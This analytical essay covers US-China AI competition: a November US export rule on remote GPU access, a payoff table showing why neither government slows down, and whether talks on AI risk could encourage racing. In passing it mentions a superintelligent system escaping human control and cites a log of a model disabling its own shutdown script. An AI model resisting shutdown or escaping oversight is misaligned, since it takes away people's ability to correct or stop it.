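In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each play to their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's account of the talks. On 19 November, the day the two met in Shenzhen, a new American rule on remote access to GPUs took effect, with broad safeguards against China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

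Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been able to rent time on them abroad. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Exporters also need licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

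The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Bessent leads both the Treasury and the AI dialogue with China. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

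Bessent saw no contradiction, telling CNBC that the race and the military understanding were "two very different" matters, that Chinese models were dangerous, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Somebody who feared loss of control might want fewer developers to have enough chips to train the largest models, but so would somebody who only wanted to beat China. A limit that also applied to American laboratories would distinguish the two motives, but the rule contains none. Worry about smuggled chips and the prospect of scrutiny by Congress may also explain the rule's timing better than Bessent's beliefs about AI do.

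### Why neither government slows down

Both governments refuse to slow AI development. Trump told Fox News after the summit that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", and Chinese leaders rejected similar calls from American executives. These refusals don't show that either government disbelieves its own warnings, because a government that believed them might also refuse.

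Some invented scores for China show why. A catastrophe scores −100, finishing ahead of America scores 10, and finishing behind scores −10. Chinese officials at first put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if both countries race, 7 per cent if only one does and 2 per cent if neither does. In the second column, they now think the danger is three times as great. In the third, they also think finishing ahead or behind matters four times as much.

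| Who races | Small danger | Three times the danger | Three times the danger, four times the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −10 | −30 | −30 |
| Only America | −17 | −31 | −61 |
| Only China | +3 | −11 | +19 |
| Neither | −2 | −6 | −6 |

When the danger is small, China does better by racing whatever America does. Once its officials think the danger is three times as great, China would still race if America raced, but would prefer to slow down if America did. An agreement is now possible, but outsiders would see no change in China's conduct until America offered an agreement. In the last column, racing is again the better choice whatever America does.

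### Could talks teach the wrong lesson?

The last column shows the danger in teaching officials about AI risk. It is hard to explain why a superintelligent system would escape human control without also explaining that it would outdo people at almost everything. An official may accept both claims and conclude that his country must build such a system first. Chinese planners could likewise use the theory of strategic stability to argue for more missiles.

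Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have sometimes started preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes them underrate the danger of rogue AI but may also make a preventive war less likely. Persuading policymakers to take superintelligence seriously could therefore make such a war more likely.

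Rendall and colleagues nevertheless favour cooperation on safety, partly for reasons that address the worry. A country wins the race only if it controls what it builds. If a superintelligent system escaped, it could end up in charge, whichever country had built it. They also cite analysts who doubt that a lead would let one side disarm the other's nuclear forces, or that it would last, since spies could steal the technology. An official who learned all this would see the race as more dangerous and winning it as less valuable, which favours an agreement.

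Officials can also pick up the wrong lesson without attending any talks. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China publicly recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese officials can read both, so talks may do more good by teaching them how control of AI can fail. The log of a model disabling its own shutdown script shows that the technology is unreliable, whereas a forecast of an intelligence explosion mostly emphasises its power.

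There is little sign that the talks led American officials to race China on AI. In June, three months before he and He Lifeng held their first AI dialogue, Bessent called China getting ahead America's biggest risk. By November he was warning about dangerous models and using them as a reason for American laboratories to press on, which shows that alarm about AI can coexist with racing.

### Do Chinese leaders take AGI seriously?

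Whether Chinese officials could learn the same lesson depends partly on whether they think AGI is near and would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. Zhang Yaqin, a prominent Tsinghua scientist, said in a December 2025 lecture that truly autonomous AGI was 15 to 20 years away. But he also warned that the risk of AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium.

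The evidence from 2026 points more the other way. The *Qiushi* article about an intelligence explosion reached party members in November. Two groups of legal scholars had already added extreme risks, including loss of control, to their proposals for a Chinese AI law. These texts show that the idea is circulating close to the leadership, but none commits the leadership to anything.

Chip purchases are a more concrete clue. Bessent told CNBC that there was a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence. If Chinese leaders believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, and that this would happen within a few years, they would probably want every H200 they could get. Bessent attributes the low orders to China's effort to build its own chips, which makes more sense if leaders expect the contest to last decades.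 However, he had reason to play down Chinese demand while defending his policy, and Washington would probably not have restricted remote access to computing power if Chinese companies did not want it.
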